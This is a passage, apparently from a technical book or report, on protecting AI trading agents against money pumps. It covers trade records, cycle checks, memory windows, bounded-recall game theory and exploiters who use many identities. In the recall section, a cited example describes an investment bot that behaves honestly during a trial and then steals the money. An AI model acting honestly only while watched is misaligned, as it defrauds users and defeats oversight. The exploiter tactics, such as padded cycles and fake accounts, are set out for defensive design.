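Suppose that each honest dealing gains the user $0.50, each dealing with an exploiter is one full lap costing $1, and the agent can't tell them apart. If a share q of its dealings are with exploiters, trading freely earns on average

0.50(1 − q) − 1.00q = 0.50 − 1.50q

per dealing. Refusing everything earns nothing, so it is better when q is above one third. One lap cancels the gains from two honest dealings.

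The one-third threshold applies to the share of dealings that are exploitative, not the share of offers. A lap of the standard pump takes three offers, while an honest dealing takes one. At the break-even point there is one lap for every two honest dealings, so exploiters make 60% of all offers. A designer who compared exploiters' share of offers with the one-third threshold would tell the agent to refuse everything far too soon.

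Suppose a month has 50 honest dealings and 40 laps. An agent that trades freely gains $25 from the honest dealings and loses $40 on the laps, for a net loss of $15. An agent that refuses every trade makes nothing. With a $10 fee cap, the agent gains $15 if the honest swaps carry no fees, the designer uses the version that stops after a full lap, and the agent can still accept the honest swaps. With a price list that blocks every lap and allows half the honest gains, it makes $12.50, so even a crude rule does better in this example than trading freely or refusing every trade.

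However, the share of exploiters depends on how the agent trades. Exploiters are drawn to an agent that trades freely and have no reason to return to one that always refuses. If a designer measures the share while the agent is refusing every trade, it may look safe to start trading, and the exploiters may then return.

### One rule for every copy

This is a reason to choose the rule as a whole, taking into account how others will respond to it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this policy selection. The agent picks a policy, which assigns an action to everything it might observe, before it knows what it will observe. An agent that selects policies can always do what a case-by-case agent would do, but not vice versa. In the paper's example, someone is about to steal an agent's source code, and it can be worth paying for a way to commit to refusing blackmail, presumably because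 a thief who reads the code will see that threats won't work. A resolute agent keeps to a plan for a particular series of offers, while a policy also covers offers nobody has thought of yet.

The difference is easy to calculate for an agent that forgets. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with three decision points that the agent can't tell apart. In trading terms, a seller makes three offers that look the same and leaves at the first refusal. Accepting two and refusing the third is worth $10, accepting all three is worth $1, and refusing earlier is worth nothing. An agent that can count gets the $10. One that can't count has to treat all three offers alike. If it accepts each with probability c, it gets on average

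10c²(1 − c) + c³

which is $1 if it always accepts, and peaks at about $1.83 when c is 20/27. The best policy without a counter is therefore to toss a weighted coin, and the counter is worth about $8.

Suppose instead that the agent currently refuses everything and reconsiders one offer at a time. Accepting just this once gains nothing because the agent expects to refuse the next offer, so it keeps refusing, although another policy would earn $1.83. Choosing case by case can leave an agent with a poor rule that no single change improves. But finding the best policy can be very hard. Tewolde and colleagues report that a commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems, so a designer will probably have to compare a few simple rules.

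The same mathematics applies to a team whose members can't communicate, such as a thousand copies of a shopping agent, because game theorists treat such a team as one player who forgets. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) discusses functional decision theory, which originally meant choosing the output of every instance of one's decision function at once. Copies that apply the same rule to the same facts reach the same decision, so they don't need to communicate. The paper also warns that selecting a policy after taking one's observations into account doesn't have the desired effect. A shopping agent therefore shouldn't reconsider its rule because of the offer it sees in a particular session.

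Identical copies of a language model can give different answers because the model's output is partly random. Ordinary code that checks each trade against the rule avoids this. The fee cap must also apply to the copies' combined spending. If five copies spend from one account and each has its own $10 cap, they can lose $50. To keep the total at $10, the designer can give each copy a $2 budget in advance or have them all use one counter.

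### Whether safety requires expected utility

These rules are relevant to the argument that the threat of exploitation will make advanced AI systems act as expected-utility maximisers. Thornley disputes this argument, and the philosopher Adam Bales also rejected it in 2023.

An expected-utility maximiser's preferences must meet four conditions, and Bales found no money pump against agents that violate one of them, continuity. Continuity roughly means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, however tiny, which may look odd but isn't a sure loss.

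Bales also doubts that capable systems will remove every weakness a pump could use. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet many of them do well in competitive markets. To run a pump, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer. An exploiter who can't do this may instead use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these.

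Consistency also has drawbacks. It takes development effort that could have gone elsewhere, and the calculations can become unmanageable if the agent distinguishes too many possible situations. The agent may also make payments that make no sense by the original preferences. If a price list puts A above C, for example, the agent will pay to swap C for A, even though a user with the cyclic preferences prefers C. Bales therefore expects exploitation to push AI systems only some way towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations where exploitation is a real danger.

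Bales also objects that any behaviour counts as maximising expected utility if the utilities can be anything. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back might value each item most when buying it. So telling an agent to maximise expected utility isn't enough to stop a money pump. The price list stops it by giving each item one value that doesn't depend on when the offer comes.

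A defender of expected utility can reply that avoiding pumps is a low standard, since an agent that never trades meets it and can still cost its user more in missed deals than any exploiter would have taken. In the example with $0.50 gains, the missed deals are worth more whenever exploiters account for less than a third of dealings. But replacing the user's preferences with a consistent ranking means giving up something the user cares about, and that could be a greater loss than an occasional pump.

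An agent that refuses only the trade that would complete a money pump misses fewer beneficial trades, but it needs a record of what it used to own.

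## What to record and how far back

A program can recognise the trade that would complete a money pump only if its record contains the right details. So a designer has to choose what to store about each offer, in what form, and for how long.

### The fields of a trade record

Take the airline that moved a traveller to the evening flight for free and then offered the morning flight back for $15. A useful entry for the second offer might look like this:

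| Field | Example | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 14 May, session 212 | Putting trades in order |
| Counterparty | The airline's booking desk | Forecasting this seller's next offer |
| Current holding | Evening flight, with route, times and cabin | Finding out later what it used to own |
| Item offered | Morning flight, with the same details | Comparing it with earlier holdings |
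| Money | $15 to pay | Adding up costs over several trades |
| Other options available | Morning flight next day, $10 | Adding them to the list of rejected options |
| Who started the dealing | The airline | Refusing unsolicited trades |
| Decision and reason | Refused, because the traveller once had this flight for free | Separating refusals by preference from refusals by rule |
| Status | Open, completed, cancelled or refunded | Knowing what it holds now |
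| Evidence | Confirmation number | Checking the entry against the airline's records |

The status field is easy to forget. If the airline cancels the evening flight and the entry still lists the swap as completed, every later check starts from the wrong holding. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) studies agents that answer from records they should no longer use, such as a plan the user has cancelled. The researchers gave five language models a summary of a memory store, showing the number of records in each state and the attribute names but no values, and tested whether the models could tell what the store could be used for. With short lists of names, none of the models reliably beat a simple program that looked up the most similar name, though two did better than the program when the researchers padded the lists to 60 names. A trade record has about ten fields, so ordinary code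 can probably handle this check.

### Checking for a cycle

To look for a cycle, a program can treat each holding as a point and each trade as an arrow from what the agent gave up to what it got, labelled with the money it paid. When an offer arrives, the program does the following:

1. It follows the arrows backwards from the current holding and lists everything the agent used to own.
2. It looks for an earlier holding equivalent to the item on offer.
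3. If it finds one, it adds up what the agent has paid since then, subtracts anything it received, and adds the price of the new offer.
4. If the total is above zero, it flags the offer, because accepting would return the agent to an old holding with less money.

In the 1955 example, Mr. S. pays $20 to swap A for C and another $20 to swap C for B. The dean then offers him A again for another $20. The program finds A at the start of the chain, adds the three prices to get $60, and flags the offer.

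A program that looks only at completed trades can't detect the cycle until Mr. S. has paid for at least one full lap. Checking each offer before accepting it saves him the third $20, but he has already lost $40 and is left with B. The check is more useful if the dean comes back, because Mr. S. can then refuse the first trade of the next lap.

Some loops are harmless. An agent that buys milk every week keeps ending up with milk and less money, so the arrows should cover only goods that it trades away, not those the user consumes. Someone who returns a pair of shoes for a $5 fee has also gone round a loop, but trying them on may have been worth $5. So it seems better to show the user a flagged trade than to block it automatically. The request for approval should include the whole chain of trades, not just the last offer.

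The cycle check fails if the same good appears under two descriptions. Airlines often sell seats on one plane under several flight numbers, and a program that compares flight numbers would treat them as different holdings. It would do better to compare what the traveller cares about, such as the route, the times and the cabin. A seller can also add a free keyring to make an old item look new. The program can handle this by checking whether the agent prefers any earlier holding to the item on offer, even if the two don't match. This turns the cycle check into the rejected-option rule, which works only if the new description doesn't change how the agent ranks the items.

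An agent that only buys, and never swaps, can waste money too. Suppose it buys one apple and two oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2. The next week the prices are reversed, and it buys two apples and one orange. It spends $5 each week, but would have spent only $4 each week if it had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, point out that an exploiter who knew the agent's plans could buy the baskets in the cheaper order, sell the agent each one when the agent wanted it, and keep the $2.

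They define the total money pump as the most that any reordering of the purchases would have saved:

max over σ of Σₜ pₜ · (xₜ − x_σ(t))

Here xₜ is the basket the agent bought at time t, pₜ is the list of prices at that time, and σ is a reordering. The total is zero exactly when one fixed set of values for the baskets explains every purchase as the best available value minus price. A program can compute it without trying every order. It looks for a value uₜ for each basket and an error εₜ ≥ 0 for each purchase such that, for every pair of times s and t,

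uₛ ≤ uₜ + pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) + εₜ

and it makes the sum of the errors as small as possible. That sum equals the total money pump.

A designer could run this calculation on an agent's log every month, before any exploiter appears. The log would have to include the prices of things the agent didn't buy. A positive total can have a harmless cause, since the user may have needed oranges for a party in the week they were expensive, but it is still a useful warning. Lanier and colleagues prove that, if prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, an exploiter who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can in the long run earn as much per purchase as one who foresees the whole sequence.

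### Exact records and searched notes

Many agents search their stored notes and conversations by similarity instead of keeping records like the one in the table. A program turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the program picks the 128 closest passages, a second model ranks them, and the agent receives the top 15. An agent that has paid 40 swap fees can't reliably add them up from 15 passages. It also can't conclude that it never turned down the morning flight just because none of the 15 mentions a refusal.

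*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that similarity search suits questions about a single fact, such as what the last flight change cost, but is the wrong tool for questions about current state, totals, links between records, or what never happened. To check for a cycle, an agent has to answer nearly every type of question in that second group.

An experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) suggests that an agent's performance can depend heavily on the kind of record it has. The language model Qwen3-235B made 128 attempts in each of two settings at tasks that required it to keep track of what it had already done. When similarity search was its only record, it passed no attempts in one setting and two in the other. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, it passed none in either. It passed 38% and 50% with the full transcript,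 and 70% and 79% when it kept its own ledger as it worked.

Another problem with notes is that whoever writes them has to decide what to leave out. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) finds that short extracted facts are easier to search than raw conversations but permanently lose fine details. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) reports a comparison in which a system that stored the user's exact words beat versions that stored summaries or compressed text on all four measures. A summary such as "changed flights, small fee" would be fine for most purposes, but checking for a cycle requires the exact flights and fee.

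Searching raw text can work well if the agent controls the search. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) finds that an agent that searches its own chat logs rivals systems with more elaborate memories. It also reproduces scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, on questions about facts that had changed since the model first read them. The model answered 48% correctly with keyword search and 28% with similarity search using a common OpenAI tool. When the answer depended on several such facts, it got 3% right with either method. Working out what an agent holds after four swaps also depends on several changed facts. A newer model would no doubt do better, but a database can answer such a question with a simple query.

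*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that someone has to design a database's fields in advance. This is hard for an assistant that might need to remember anything, but much easier for trades, where the fields are mostly obvious. A sensible agent would keep its trades in a database and use free text for the user's reasons and tastes.

The designer also has to decide who writes the entries. The self-written ledger did well in the experiment with Qwen3-235B, but in the same paper's simulated week of 80 steps, where some information reached the agent only through hidden channels, the agent's own ledger missed updates and a record kept by the system worked better. Code between the model and the seller can log every offer as it arrives, including those the agent refuses, and fill in completed trades from the confirmations. The model then only has to add its reasons.

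### Padding the cycle

Even an exact record may go back only so far. The simplest kind of agent memory, which *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes in its survey, keeps everything in order and drops the oldest material when space runs out. Suppose an agent with preferential gaps follows the rejected-option rule but has a memory window of k trades, so it remembers only the last k options it gave up. An exploiter can then pad the pump with extra swaps:

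1. The agent gives up A for B₁, and A goes on its list.
2. The exploiter leads it through k further swaps, from B₁ to B₂ and so on up to Bₖ₊₁. The agent can't rank any of these goods against each other, or against A and A⁻. Each swap adds an entry to the list, and the last one pushes A off.
3. The exploiter offers A⁻ for Bₖ₊₁. Nothing left on the list is better than A⁻, so the rule permits the trade.

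The lap takes 1 + k + 1 = k + 2 trades. With no memory, k is zero and the lap is the familiar two-trade pump. The next lap starts from A⁻ and ends with A minus two payments, so a longer window slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

The exploiter doesn't need a large stock of goods for this. If the agent's memory window holds three entries, the exploiter can take it from A to B, C, B and C, and then to A⁻. The exploiter would need new goods only if the agent merged repeated entries. An agent that tosses a coin at each gap will accept half of the offers on average.

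The agent is easier to exploit if refused offers also take up places in the window. After the first swap, the exploiter can offer k ballpoint pens at $500 each. The agent turns them all down, and by the last pen it has forgotten A. A lap then takes only two completed trades, however long the window is.

A longer window can still make the pump unprofitable. If each trade costs the exploiter $0.05 and a lap brings in $1, the profit per lap is

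1 − 0.05(k + 2) = 0.90 − 0.05k

dollars. That is 40 cents with a window of 10, and nothing with a window of 18. In general, if a lap yields f and each trade costs c, the pump stops paying at k = f/c − 2. A designer usually knows neither number. If the agent's gap is wide enough for a $5 fee, the window has to be 98 trades long. If the fee is $1 but software has cut the cost of a trade to a tenth of a cent, it has to be 998. A window measured in days is weaker still, because an exploiter can get past a 90-day limit by waiting 90 days.

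### Keeping only the best rejected options

The padded cycle works because the agent deletes its oldest entries instead of its redundant ones. Suppose X and Y are both on the list and the agent prefers Y to X. If its preferences are transitive, anything worse than X is also worse than Y, so Y alone forbids everything that X forbids, and the agent can safely delete X.

None of the rejected options left on the list is better than another. Suppose the traveller's agent has turned down the plain morning flight, the same flight with a $20 voucher, and the same flight with a $30 voucher. It needs to keep only the last. If the agent can rank any two options of the same kind, it needs at most one entry per kind. After a thousand offers involving two flights and various vouchers, the list has at most two entries.

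This stops the padded cycle at any length. None of the goods B₁ to Bₖ₊₁ is better than A, so A stays on the list and the agent refuses A⁻. The pens don't remove A either. They only add one entry, for the cheapest pen the agent has refused.

An exploiter could still try to fill the list with new kinds of goods. If the designer has set a maximum length, the agent must not make room by deleting entries that still forbid something. When the list is full, the agent can stop making sideways swaps and accept only offers that it strictly prefers to what it holds. It then needs no further entries. Suppose the agent holds B and refuses X, which it can't rank against B. If a later improvement on B were worse than X, then by transitivity B would also be worse than X, and the agent could have ranked them.

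Deleting entries isn't safe with cyclic preferences. An agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A that has rejected both A and C would delete A, because it prefers C to A. It could then take B, since B isn't worse than C. The full list would have forbidden B, because B is worse than A.

A short list of the best rejected options can also fail when preferences change. If a traveller who prefers window seats turns down a free aisle seat, the agent may delete that seat from its list. If the traveller later comes to prefer the aisle, the agent might pay for a seat it could have had for free. So it makes sense to check offers against the short list but keep the full trade record elsewhere, for as long as storage and privacy allow, so the agent can rebuild the list when preferences change. The agent also needs the full record to forecast what a seller will do next.

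### How much more an exploiter has to remember

Game theorists have studied what happens when one side remembers more than the other. Their usual example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins $1 if the coins match, and the other wins $1 if they don't. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, while one whose choices are predictable loses every round.

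Lehrer (1988), in *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies*, considered repeated two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and each side can base its move only on a fixed number of recent rounds. Suppose the weaker player recalls n rounds and the stronger one recalls Q(n), which is at least n. If

ln Q(n) / n → 0

as n grows, the extra memory is worth nothing in the limit. Each side gets what it would get in a single round with good random play. To gain from its longer memory, the stronger player needs one that grows exponentially with the other's. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, note that a large enough exponential advantage does pay, and that it reduces the weaker player to what it could get if the other side knew its move in advance.

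*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) proves the same kind of result but measures memory by the number of states in an automaton. An automaton's current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Unlike a player with a memory window, an automaton can keep one old fact while discarding recent ones. If the weaker player has n states and the stronger one has Q(n), the advantage vanishes under the same condition as in Lehrer's result. The 1991 version also proves that the stronger player wins completely if it has at least n times as many states as there are different automata of size n. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* lowers this threshold to exp(Kn), for any K above the natural logarithm of the number of moves the weaker player has. In matching pennies, this threshold grows slightly faster than 2ⁿ.

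The weaker player picks a random pattern of n moves at the start and repeats it forever. An opponent with m states begins each repetition in one of those states, so it has at most m ways of playing against the pattern. The chance that any given one does much better than break even shrinks exponentially with n, so m must also grow exponentially for the opponent to gain much. An opponent with enough states can memorise the pattern and win every round from then on.

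A computer can easily have the exponentially larger number of states needed. Memorising a pattern of 20 coin faces takes about a million states, which is only 20 bits of storage, and a seller's server has far more than that. Under Lehrer's more demanding measure, the stronger player would need to look back over something like a million rounds to beat a player that looks back over 20, although many sellers do keep logs of that size.

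A player whose memory grows slowly can protect itself even against an opponent that remembers every move. In *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, Neyman and Okada (2009) describe an argument by Lehrer in which the player draws a long random sequence of moves in advance. If no stretch of k moves occurs twice, the player can use its last k moves to find its place in the sequence and play the next move. In 1,000 rounds of matching pennies with a memory of 30 rounds, the chance of a repeated stretch is less than one in 2,000. Neyman and Okada prove that in a game without a fixed end, it is enough for the memory at round t to grow slightly faster than 2 log₂ t, which is about 40 rounds of memory after a million rounds of play. If the memory grows more slowly than half of log₂ t, the player does no better than if it remembered nothing.

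Despite these results, an agent with a short memory window can still be money-pumped. The theorems describe what a player can guarantee with the best strategy its memory allows. A trading agent can guarantee no losses by refusing every offer, which requires no memory. The agent in the padded cycle loses money because it follows its preferences and its rule instead, and the exploiter only has to count to k + 2. Lehrer's and Ben-Porath's results are more relevant when an agent has to be unpredictable, for example when haggling over a price or choosing which deliveries to inspect.

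Bavly and Peretz study an agent with two opponents. In one example, three players each pick a side, and the third loses $1 if all three pick the same one. The third player loses an average of 25 cents a round if the first two choose independently and at random, but 50 cents if they coordinate. They can coordinate without communicating if the third player doesn't remember enough to spot the pattern in their moves. Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of coordination is at most proportional to k/m, where k is the larger of the two opponents' memories and m is the third player's. So m has to grow faster than k, and in some games even a memory ten times as long as the opponents' isn't enough.

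Letting the other side read the agent's memory can also hurt the agent. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) examines a game in which a player can guarantee a long-run average payoff of nearly one half, but almost nothing if its memory is finite and the opponent can read it. This is a good reason to hide the agent's list of rejected options from a seller, who could otherwise see when A has dropped out of the window and offer A⁻ then.

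### What recall is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player gains from a perfect memory. They define the value of recall as a ratio:

value of recall = payoff with perfect recall / payoff without it

An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it once knew and did, but learns nothing new. The value of recall is the ratio of what the agent earns with perfect recall to what it earns without it. In one example, a player earns 3/2 on average with recall and 2/3 without it, so the value of recall is 2.25. The player would earn 2 if it also saw the result of a chance event that had been hidden from it, but that doesn't count as recall because the player never knew the result. For the agent that had to accept exactly two of three identical-looking offers, the value of recall is $10 divided by $1.83, or about 5.5.

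The value of recall has no upper limit. Suppose Lenny must choose left or right n times, for an even number n, and wins $1 only if he goes left for the first half and right for the second. His memory is wiped after each choice, so he can't tell one choice from another. His best strategy is to toss a coin each time, which wins with probability 1/2ⁿ. The value of recall is therefore 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten choices.

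An agent can also lose a lot by forgetting a chance event. Dory sees which of n equally likely events has happened and has to name it twice, but she has forgotten it by the second time. She then has to guess, so the value of recall is n.

Berker and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways a single player can gain from recall. If there are no chance events and the player never meets two situations that look the same in one run, the value of recall is 1, because the player can plan the best moves beforehand and follow them. This fits money pumps quite well. An agent that knows every offer in advance, can tell the offers apart and will stick to a plan doesn't need a trade record. It needs one when offers come as surprises or when a seller repeats them.

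Better memory can also do harm. In another of their examples, Alice considers giving her money to an investment bot called Bobble, starting with a free trial. If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly throughout, because cheating would probably get it caught during the trial. Alice knows this and invests, and both gain. If Bobble has perfect recall, it will behave honestly during the trial and then steal the money. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both end up worse off than they could have been, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

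A single player can always ignore what it remembers, so recall can't make its best plan worse. But recall can hurt a player that looks for improvements one decision at a time. With more memory, the player can distinguish more situations. It may then avoid one of them because it would choose badly there, and never correct the bad choice because it never gets there. Berker and colleagues show that this problem goes away under perfect recall if the player has to consider every situation it could have reached, but that it can come back when the player gains only part of its missing memory.

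Most real agents will have partial memory, so a designer has to choose which facts to keep. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the best ones is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is still NP-hard even with a tool that instantly gives the best achievable payoff for any choice of what to remember. It is much easier for an agent that has transitive preferences and follows the rejected-option rule, because comparing two rejected options is enough to tell whether the agent can forget one of them.

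## Exploiters who use many identities

An exploiter can usually open another account easily, so it largely controls what appears in the trade record's counterparty field. This makes the field an unreliable basis for the agent's defences, such as adding up its losses to each seller and refusing to deal with the bad ones.

### One lap, three accounts

Suppose an exploiter runs the standard pump from three accounts, and A⁻ is A with $5 less:

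| Trade | Account | Agent's record of this account | Agent's holdings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | 1 | One free swap | A, C |
| B for C | 2 | One free swap | A, C, B |
| A⁻ for B | 3 | One swap for $5 | A, C, B, then A with $5 less |

Each of the three accounts has dealt with the agent only once, and two of them have taken no money. The agent preferred what it got in every trade, so it would probably give all three good ratings.

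One possible safeguard is to limit what the agent can lose to each counterparty. Suppose the agent stops paying any seller that has already received $5 in fees, and a new identity costs $0.50. The exploiter collects $5 on the first lap and makes a profit of $3.50 after the cost of opening three accounts. For each later lap, it only has to replace account 3, so its profit is $4.50. After 20 laps, the agent has lost $100 and the exploiter has made $89.

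If the limit is L and an identity costs c, each replacement identity earns the exploiter L − c. The limit therefore works only if it is no higher than c. Here an identity costs 50 cents, and a limit that low would prevent the agent from paying an honest airline's $15 rebooking fee.

The other design tracks the agent's own holdings. The cycle check traces B back to C and C back to A, and flags the third offer whoever makes it. Neither this check, the rejected-option rule, nor a fee cap that covers all sellers together uses the counterparty field.

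New accounts make it harder for the agent to forecast offers, because it has no record of a seller it has never met. It can partly make up for this by counting, across all sellers, how often a free swap is followed by an offer to return the old item for a fee.

### False names in auctions

Auction theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, show that a well-known auction design is not false-name-proof. In that design, each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value that the other bidders get.

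Suppose two goods are for sale. One bidder values each at $7 and the pair at $14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at $12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays $12, the value the rival loses. But the bidder could use two names and bid $7 for one good under each. The rival would win the pair, worth $12, if the first name were absent, and the other participants get only $7 of value when it is present, so the first name pays the $5 difference. The second name also pays $5, so the bidder pays $10 in total.

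Yokoo and his co-authors prove that no auction for combinations of goods can both be false-name-proof and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. The same numbers show why. Two separate bidders who want one good each can't be made to pay more than about $5 each, because a bid just above $5 would still win. A false-name-proof auction therefore can't charge one bidder much more than $10 for both goods. But then a bidder who values the goods at $5.50 each could claim to value them at $7 each, win them from a rival who values the pair more, pay about $10 and gain about $1. Some auctions avoid the problem, such as those for identical goods where each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

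The per-seller limit isn't false-name-proof, because it starts a new total for every name. The cycle check doesn't depend on names, so it is false-name-proof and also works against three people who conspire. Yokoo and colleagues treat false names as a restricted form of collusion.

### Why an agent can't count its counterparties

A designer might try to make the per-seller limit work by ensuring that nobody has more than one account. When one participant poses as many, it is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard this is to prevent in a network whose members know each other only through messages.

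Without a trusted authority, the only direct way for two accounts to prove they are different participants is to do something together that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, the agent could give each seller a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. But a seller with 1,000 times the computing power can pass as 1,000 sellers. The agent also has to test all the sellers at once, because otherwise one computer can solve the puzzles in turn and pass as any number of sellers. That is awkward for a shopping agent, which may meet its sellers weeks apart.

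Asking known sellers to vouch for new ones doesn't stop an exploiter from using many identities. If the agent requires three vouchers, an exploiter who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an exploiter with one weak computer can collect vouchers from honest participants if they test accounts at different times. With 3,000 honest participants and three vouchers per account, it can get 1,000 accounts accepted.

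Douceur concludes that a large network can't keep identities distinct without some central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. That authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a system that tells computers apart by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns the addresses.

Open platforms for AI agents seem to support this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. According to *AgentValve* (2026), blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. A large number of identities may therefore be poor evidence of how many independent sellers there are.

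### The cost of distrusting newcomers

If people can replace their identities freely, the obvious response is to treat every newcomer with suspicion. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the losses this causes. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

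If identities are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If identities are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Players can prevent this by making newcomers pay their dues. A newcomer has to cooperate while established players sometimes cheat them, so starting again costs more than cheating gains. The average payoff per round is then about

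1 − α/(2 − α)

which is 0.95 points if a tenth of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating after the first case of cheating, but then one slip would ruin the whole market.

An entry fee lets players trust newcomers, but it can keep out honest players who are poor. Suppose a wealthy player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Cheating gains 1 point, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the wealthy player. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds would earn only about 10 points in total, so they won't pay 100 to join.

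In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested AI buyers in a simulated used-car market where one dishonest seller ran several of the 12 seller accounts. When an account's reputation fell below 0.3, the seller replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. Buyers using Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 coped fairly well. The dishonest accounts received less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them, and 10% to 17% when there were nine. But the number of bids also fell, from about ten per round to six. Some of that drop came from the buyers' suspicion, though there were also fewer cars from honest sellers to buy.

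Telling buyers to compare each car's price and description with the seller's reputation cut the dishonest share by roughly 30% in a test with six such accounts. This wouldn't help against a money pump, where the goods can be exactly as described. Starting new accounts at a score of 0.3 would remove the benefit of replacing a bad account, but honest newcomers would also start with that low score.

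A shopping agent could impose a milder form of dues by giving all new sellers one shared allowance, say $5 a month in swap fees. An exploiter with a hundred new accounts could then take no more than an exploiter with one. But an exploiter who uses up the allowance also shuts out honest newcomers until the next month. *AgentValve* proposes a payment protocol with a similar aim. It caps a buyer's exposure so that an exploiter gains nothing from extra identities.

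### What a verified identity proves

Several companies are building ways to identify AI agents, mostly so that sellers and banks can trust the buyer's agent. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests so that a merchant can recognise it as a trusted agent interested in a specific product. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent run by J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit received requests for currency trades from an agent run by Hyundai Card. The J.P. Morgan agent checked the other agent's identity and authority, compared each request with a signed mandate, and could then execute the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it.

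An agent that needs protection from a money pump needs to know about the seller. If sellers use agents too, the same methods could identify them to a limited extent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates identity (who is acting, for whom and with what authority) from claims about reliability. As Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*, the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can't guarantee what an agent will do. A seller's agent with perfect credentials can still offer all three trades of the standard pump while acting within its authority.

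The credential also has to identify the person or company that gets the money, because a per-seller limit has to apply to them. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that internet standards haven't always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Identifying either is little use for a per-seller limit, since two unrelated shops may use the same software and one exploiter can run a thousand copies.

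*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that platforms might require agents to be tied to a legal identity for this reason. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a scheme that lets an agent prove its identity and permissions without revealing sensitive information. Suppose such a requirement raises the cost of a new identity from $0.50 to $50. An exploiter who replaces an identity after taking $5 from one agent now loses $45. But if 1,000 copies of the agent each tolerate losing up to $5 to any one seller, the exploiter can take $5,000 with a single identity. To prevent this, the copies would have to share one loss limit, or at least warn each other about the exploiter.

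The basic rules for identifying AI agents are not yet settled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task. If it lasts for one task, every offer may appear to come from a stranger. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

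Permanent identities reduce privacy because they make it easier to link what someone does in different places. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Sellers who can connect such requests also learn a lot about the traveller's preferences, which an exploiter needs to know to design a money pump.

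Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and gives them exactly one pseudonym per market. The intermediary signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People then can't shed a bad reputation within a market, and their pseudonym there doesn't reveal what they do in other markets. The scheme still needs an authority that can tell people apart, as Douceur's result suggests it would.

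### What counterparty records are still good for

An agent needs to know who made a promise to hold them to it. If an airline says that a traveller can change back for free within 24 hours, the agent should store the confirmation with the airline's name, preferably signed, since it can't hold the airline to a forged promise. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's payment protocol for agents uses signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction and returns receipts. These receipts would make good entries in a trade record.

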